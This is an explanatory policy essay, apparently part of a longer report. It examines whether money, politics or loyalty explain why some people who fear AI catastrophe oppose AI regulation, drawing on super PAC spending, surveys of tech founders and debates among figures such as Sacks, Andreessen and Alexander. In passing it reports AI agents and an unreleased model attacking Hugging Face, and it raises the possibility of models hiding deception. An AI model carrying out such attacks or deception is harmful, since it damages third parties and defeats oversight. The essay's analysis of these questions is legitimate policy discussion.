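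Voting against a weak law can make sense if passing it would make a strong one less likely. Suppose someone thinks the risk of catastrophe is 95% with no law, 94% with a weak one and 30% with a ban. If they see a 20% chance of a ban after the weak law fails, the overall risk is 82%. If passing the weak law would satisfy the public and cut the chance of a ban to 10%, it would raise the risk to about 88%. But if passing it would get governments used to regulating AI and raise the chance of a ban to 30%, it would lower the risk to about 75%.

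California offers some evidence for each possibility. After the attack on Hugging Face, Mission Local asked the governor's office about his veto of SB 1047, and the office pointed to the weaker SB 53, which he had signed. But SB 53 also inspired the laws in New York and Illinois, and the Illinois law goes further by requiring audits. So far, weak laws seem to have led to slightly stronger ones, but no American state has come close to a ban.

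### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo shared enough of these doubts to think the question was which specific rules to adopt. In his exchange with Tabarrok, he said that if he had a megaphone, he wouldn't use it to call for more AI regulation. He favoured targeted rules, but was very concerned about whether governments would implement even those well.

His minimal proposal would require a company to disclose what its internal systems can do and why it trusts them. This avoids several of the problems in 1a3orn's stories. No official would need to approve an experiment or predict the next danger, and writing down why a model is safe is closer to real safety work than fixing its face recognition. If a company's only argument was that it had trained the model to behave and had seen no evidence of deception, outsiders could at least see that.

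SB 53 requires less than this. Companies send their assessments of internal use to the state, and they don't have to publish a report on a new model until they release the model. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. Under Kokotajlo's rule, OpenAI would have had to describe that model's abilities publicly. This might not have prevented the attack, and someone would still have had to check whether the description was true.

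The sceptics' objections apply much more strongly to the most far-reaching proposal, a single United Nations project for research on human-level AI. One body would decide which large experiments went ahead, and powerful member countries could try to capture it. But the project would be less likely to go out of date than an ordinary law, because its members would vote on each major training run after their own experts had argued about whether it was safe.

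## Do money, politics and group loyalty explain it better?

Money explains which AI rules companies support better than it explains what their leaders believe about the danger. It also can't explain everyone who fears a catastrophe and opposes regulation, since many of these people earn nothing from AI.

### What should we see if the cynics are right?

The simplest cynical theory is that people who make money from AI will resist costly rules whatever they believe. If so, their p(doom) should make no difference to how they lobby.

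Other cynics think the warnings are marketing. A customer who hears that an AI could kill everyone may conclude that it is capable enough to be useful at work. The investor Michael Burry, who foresaw the 2008 housing collapse, calls the recent warnings "hype and puffery", according to Goble's *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety* (2026). On this view, an executive can consistently warn of extinction and then fight a safety law, because he never believed the warning.

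The capture theory is that companies warn of doom to get rules that shut out their rivals. It predicts that they will ask for regulation, while the profit theory predicts that they will oppose it. Neither fits the whole record. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047 in 2024 and later sent a sheriff to the home of a campaigner for SB 53. In September 2026, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* quotes his conclusion that the "AI policy window is open, for now" and that OpenAI intended to use it.

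Perhaps a company resists rules until it expects some law to pass, then tries to shape that law. This would explain OpenAI's behavior well, but so would a sincere change of mind after its own agents attacked Hugging Face. Because the theory allows for both opposition and support, it can explain almost anything a company does, unless we also ask who would pay for a particular rule.

### Whom would the rules shut out?

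David Sacks has made the charge of regulatory capture more forcefully than anyone. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) traces his remarks. In May 2025 he called losing control of a superintelligence a legitimate worry, but said people were hyping such concerns far beyond the evidence. That October he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he described a proposed body for testing models before release as a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

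When Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown in September, Sacks told them to go ahead. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he wrote that their two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission. If they demanded rules as a condition of slowing down, he would conclude that they wanted regulatory capture. His argument is weaker if other American companies are close behind, as Amodei says they are.

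According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks also objects that Amodei's plan imposes fixed costs, which large companies can absorb and small ones can't. Suppose audits and paperwork cost $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $500 million. Whether this protects the large company depends on which companies have to bear these costs. California's SB 53 exempts smaller start-ups from its heaviest duties, which gives them a slight advantage, at least until they grow.

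Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out that Amodei calls for audits in his September essay but doesn't mention product liability, which would grow with the harm a product did. This is a fair criticism, although an omission from one essay is weak evidence of a motive. The column also argues that Meta has the most to lose. Meta's open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months, and the column predicts that they will catch up unless Washington prevents it. But rules that slowed only the leading companies would help Meta catch up. Regulation would protect Anthropic only if it also restrained open models, for instance by requiring safeguards that users couldn't remove. Such a rule has both a safety rationale and a commercial one, so support for it wouldn't show which mattered more.

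The proposed evaluators have a clearer conflict of interest. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR, which Amodei favours for the job, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. A government could avoid this conflict by choosing other evaluators.

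Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, made a broader version of the argument in 2023. Economists call it "Baptists and Bootleggers", after Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was harmful, and bootleggers profited from the ban because it removed their legal competitors. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually get what they want, even when the Baptists are sincere and right. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers hoped would deal with "too big to fail" banks. He says those banks are now much larger.

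Someone with a high p(doom) could accept this argument and oppose a bill whose aims they shared. Andreessen is not such a person, since he considers the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He also suspects that some of the Baptists are bootleggers, because people now earn a living by worrying about AI, and he advises readers to judge worried AI developers by their actions. The same suspicion applies to him, because his firm has billions of dollars invested in AI companies. Brewers and distillers also had a financial interest in opposing Prohibition.

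AI could be dangerous even if AI companies hope to shape the rules in their own favor. Malone News compares AI with meatpacking, where the large Chicago companies had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to them. When Congress extended inspection in 1906, these companies got taxpayers to keep paying for the inspectors, while smaller competitors had to meet the same requirements. The packing houses really were filthy, even though the large companies gained from inspection.

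### Are the warnings sincere?

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), published in October, Scott Alexander calls the marketing and capture stories "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

Experts without a company to promote are just as worried. AI Impacts' latest survey, for example, found widespread worry among researchers who were mostly academics. Other people risked losing money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion but says he isn't worried.

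For years, most leaders of the largest technology companies played down fears of an AI catastrophe. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI. If such fears were good marketing, these companies should have been spreading them too.

Alexander's second reason is that the leaders were worried about AI before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long debate about AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky in October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he hoped to get AI organisations to cooperate on safety. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley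 recalled that Greg Brockman, an OpenAI executive, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

The third reason is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb", because a company that frightens people in the hope of mild regulation may get something much worse. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw what the leading companies are trying to build. This is the weakest of the three arguments, because companies sometimes adopt foolish strategies.

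This evidence as a whole makes it very unlikely that the warnings are mostly marketing, but it is less informative about any one executive. For instance, Altman's warnings from before he co-founded OpenAI can't show what he believed later.

Insincerity was also the easiest explanation for why some people who warn of an AI catastrophe oppose regulation. If their warnings are sincere, their opposition still needs explaining. Alexander doesn't need to explain it, because he is defending people who warn of catastrophe and then ask for restraint.

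One possibility is motivated reasoning, in which people sincerely reach the conclusions that suit them. An AI executive can believe there is a 20% chance of catastrophe without giving up much, as long as the belief doesn't oblige him to stop building AI. He may find it harder to be impartial about whether a particular law would help, because his company's value may depend on the answer and there is little evidence either way. Self-interest could therefore distort his estimate of how much the law would reduce the risk without changing his p(doom). He might be a little too ready to believe that the law would let China overtake America, or that his own safeguards were good enough.

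Selection could produce the same result without changing anyone's mind. Leading companies need investors to pay for enormous amounts of computing power. A founder who accepts every costly limit may lose those investors and fall behind, so the people still running leading companies will tend to be those who found reasons to continue.

### Does dislike of regulation come before any view on AI?

People in technology may oppose rules for AI because they oppose most rules for business. The best evidence comes from Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), who surveyed founders and chief executives of technology companies in February 2017 for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*. They approached 4,245 people, received 691 replies and analysed the 603 from American citizens and residents. Most respondents were millionaires.

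These entrepreneurs were not typical libertarians. Three-quarters had supported Hillary Clinton for president, 82% wanted universal health care even if it meant higher taxes, and 76% favoured raising taxes on incomes above $250,000. But 82% thought the government should make it easier to fire workers. Asked to choose from four combinations of policies, 60% said the government should tax the wealthy to fund social programmes but should not tightly regulate business. Only 35% of Democratic donors, 21% of Republican donors and 30% of millionaires in the general public chose that combination.

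If these views were simply self-interest, we would expect millionaires to resist higher taxes on themselves. Broockman and his colleagues also tested self-interest with an experiment. They asked half the respondents whether Uber, the taxi app, was fair to raise prices at busy times, and the other half whether florists were fair to raise them on holidays. Among the entrepreneurs, 93% defended Uber and 96% defended the florists, who were outside their industry. Most Democrats and Republicans in the general public thought the florists were unfair.

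This outlook seems to begin before people have a company to protect. In March 2018, 57% of Stanford's computer science students favored taxing the wealthy but not tightly regulating business, compared with 39% of its biology students. Some of the computer science students may have been thinking of their future companies, but self-interest doesn't easily explain why they wanted to tax their future incomes.

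Broockman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish causation. They also never asked about AI catastrophe, only about matters such as taxis, drones and labour law, where a later government can usually correct a mistake. An entrepreneur who generally dislikes regulation might make an exception for extinction. Some of the AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter may have made that exception, though employees may think differently from founders. Testing whether a general outlook outweighs fear would require asking the same people about ordinary regulation, their p(doom) and a specific AI law, and there seems to be no such survey.

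### Where did the political money go?

Political spending is a good test of how much weight people give their stated fears, because donors are choosing between candidates who would do different things. Two networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections, opposed each other over AI in the 2026 midterms.

The super PAC Leading the Future opposes strict AI rules. Its spokesman said it wanted a "smart national regulatory framework", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Brockman and his wife gave $25 million of its first $125 million, and the other $100 million was tied to a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group, although the company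 says it is independent.

Public First supports stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that its main organisation had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic was spending far less on ordinary lobbying a year earlier. tportal's Croatian report *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv* puts that spending at $910,000 in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times the previous quarter's total.

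| Donor | Stated view of the danger | Political money for the 2026 elections |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of a16z | Andreessen, 2023: AI deciding to kill humanity is a "category error" | $116 million, mainly to Republicans |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Greg Brockman, November 2026: superintelligence "may also be beyond our control" | $25 million to Leading the Future and $25 million to a pro-Trump super PAC |
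| Anthropic | Amodei, September 2025: 25% chance of things going really badly | About $40 million to Public First |
| Elon Musk | 10 to 20% chance of AI "going bad" | More than $445 million, about half of it to support Republicans in Texas |

The table combines figures from Scripps News, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions* and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026). Andreessen's spending fits both his beliefs and his investments, so it doesn't show which of them motivates him. Anthropic's spending fits Amodei's stated fears, but Sacks would say it also fits a plan to capture the regulator. Musk supports many causes besides AI, so his spending is weak evidence of how he weighs the risk.

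Brockman is the most revealing case. In February 2026 he defended his donations by saying that OpenAI's mission was "bigger than companies" and that he wanted to support politicians who backed AI despite its unpopularity. He had pledged Leading the Future another $25 million, but around the end of September he told staff he had no plans to give more. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes his explanation that the group "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction. Two months later, he and Altman wrote a memo calling for shared limits on superintelligence, under which companies would prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

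The donations and the memo conflict, but they are more than a year apart. Brockman may have become more worried in between, as many people did that summer. However, he stopped donating because of the effect on OpenAI and its staff, not because he had begun to doubt the group's policies.

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms and Public First more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit. In one New York primary, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. The profit theory explains why donors with large AI investments would choose Bores as their first major target, but it doesn't predict that an AI company would help fund a group that outspent the industry's main campaign against regulation.

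### Loyalty to a party or a company

Party loyalty explains little of the two networks' spending. Common Dreams reports that, by a New York Times calculation in the autumn, their four main super PACs had spent $28 million on 21 Democrats and nearly $19 million on 30 Republicans. Before Brockman gave $25 million to the pro-Trump group, his largest political donation had been $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. AI policy, or influence over it, seems to have mattered more to him than party.

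Loyalty may matter more to people deciding whom to believe. Sacks suggested that the September calls for a slowdown could turn out to be an "election-season psyop", and a Republican who agreed with him might fear AI and still reject any bill that Anthropic liked. If party loyalty were decisive, support for AI rules should depend on which party controls the White House. Pew found that confidence in the government as a regulator changes this way, but that doesn't show that support does, and majorities in both parties thought in 2026 that the government was doing too little. Partisans may therefore disagree mostly about which officials to trust with a new law.

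Loyalty to a company can make racing to build superintelligence look responsible. New Humanist describes a trend of AI leaders believing that their own superintelligence will save humanity and that their rivals' will destroy it. In 2016 Musk warned that Google DeepMind could create an AI dictatorship, and he now says that his own company can be trusted with superintelligence.

Suppose four companies are equally likely to build superintelligence first. Each believes the risk of catastrophe is 10% if it wins and 30% if another company does, so each puts the overall risk at 25%. Each would expect the risk to rise to 30% if it dropped out, so staying in the race seems to make the world safer. But the four can't all be right about one another. If the risk is really 30% whoever wins, none of them reduces it by staying in.

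People who believe this about their company have a reason to oppose rules that restrain only their company, though they may welcome rules that apply to everyone. They may also think a licensing system would cause delays that mainly help reckless developers. They can believe this sincerely, but the belief also serves the financial interests of anyone with a salary and shares in the company.

Two Anthropic employees with similar fears made different choices in September 2026. Jacob Coxon put the chance of human extinction within the decade at 10% and resigned, saying that the companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger publicly supported Coxon's warning and acknowledged that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, but he stayed. Coxon's resignation is evidence that he was sincere. Hubinger may think that alignment research does more good inside a leading company,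 so his decision to stay isn't evidence of insincerity.

Alexander has defended that choice. He still wants a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Without one, he thinks, people will be safer if AI companies employ staff who care about alignment. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a "damn good reason" to continue. Both men want governments to act, so people can disagree about working for an AI company without disagreeing about whether to regulate AI.

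### How could anyone tell self-interest from sincere argument?

The most useful evidence would be what people said before they joined an AI company, while they worked there and after they left. If self-interest shapes their views, opposition to costly rules should grow when they join and shrink when they leave, even if their p(doom) stays the same.

The few public cases give mixed evidence. Amodei wanted AI companies to cooperate in 2017 and wants it now, but in between, while running an AI company, he asked for weaker laws. Dean Ball moved towards compulsory rules while working at OpenAI, but OpenAI was moving the same way. Matthew Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, in 2025. He had already opposed very strong controls in April 2024, so the company can't have caused his opposition, though it may have strengthened it.

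People who quit are unrepresentative, because many have changed their minds before they leave. An anonymous survey of the same employees over several years would avoid this problem. Researchers could ask them about their shares, their p(doom) and their views on two specific rules, one that would mostly burden their employer and one that would mostly burden a competitor. Sincere sceptics of regulation should judge both rules by the same standard.

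Another test is whether people change their position when someone meets their objection. An executive who opposes a pause only because China would continue should support one that binds China and allows inspections. One who objects to audits only because small companies can't afford them should accept a law that exempts small companies. People may have more than one good reason to oppose a law, but self-interest becomes a more likely explanation if they raise a new objection each time someone answers the last one.
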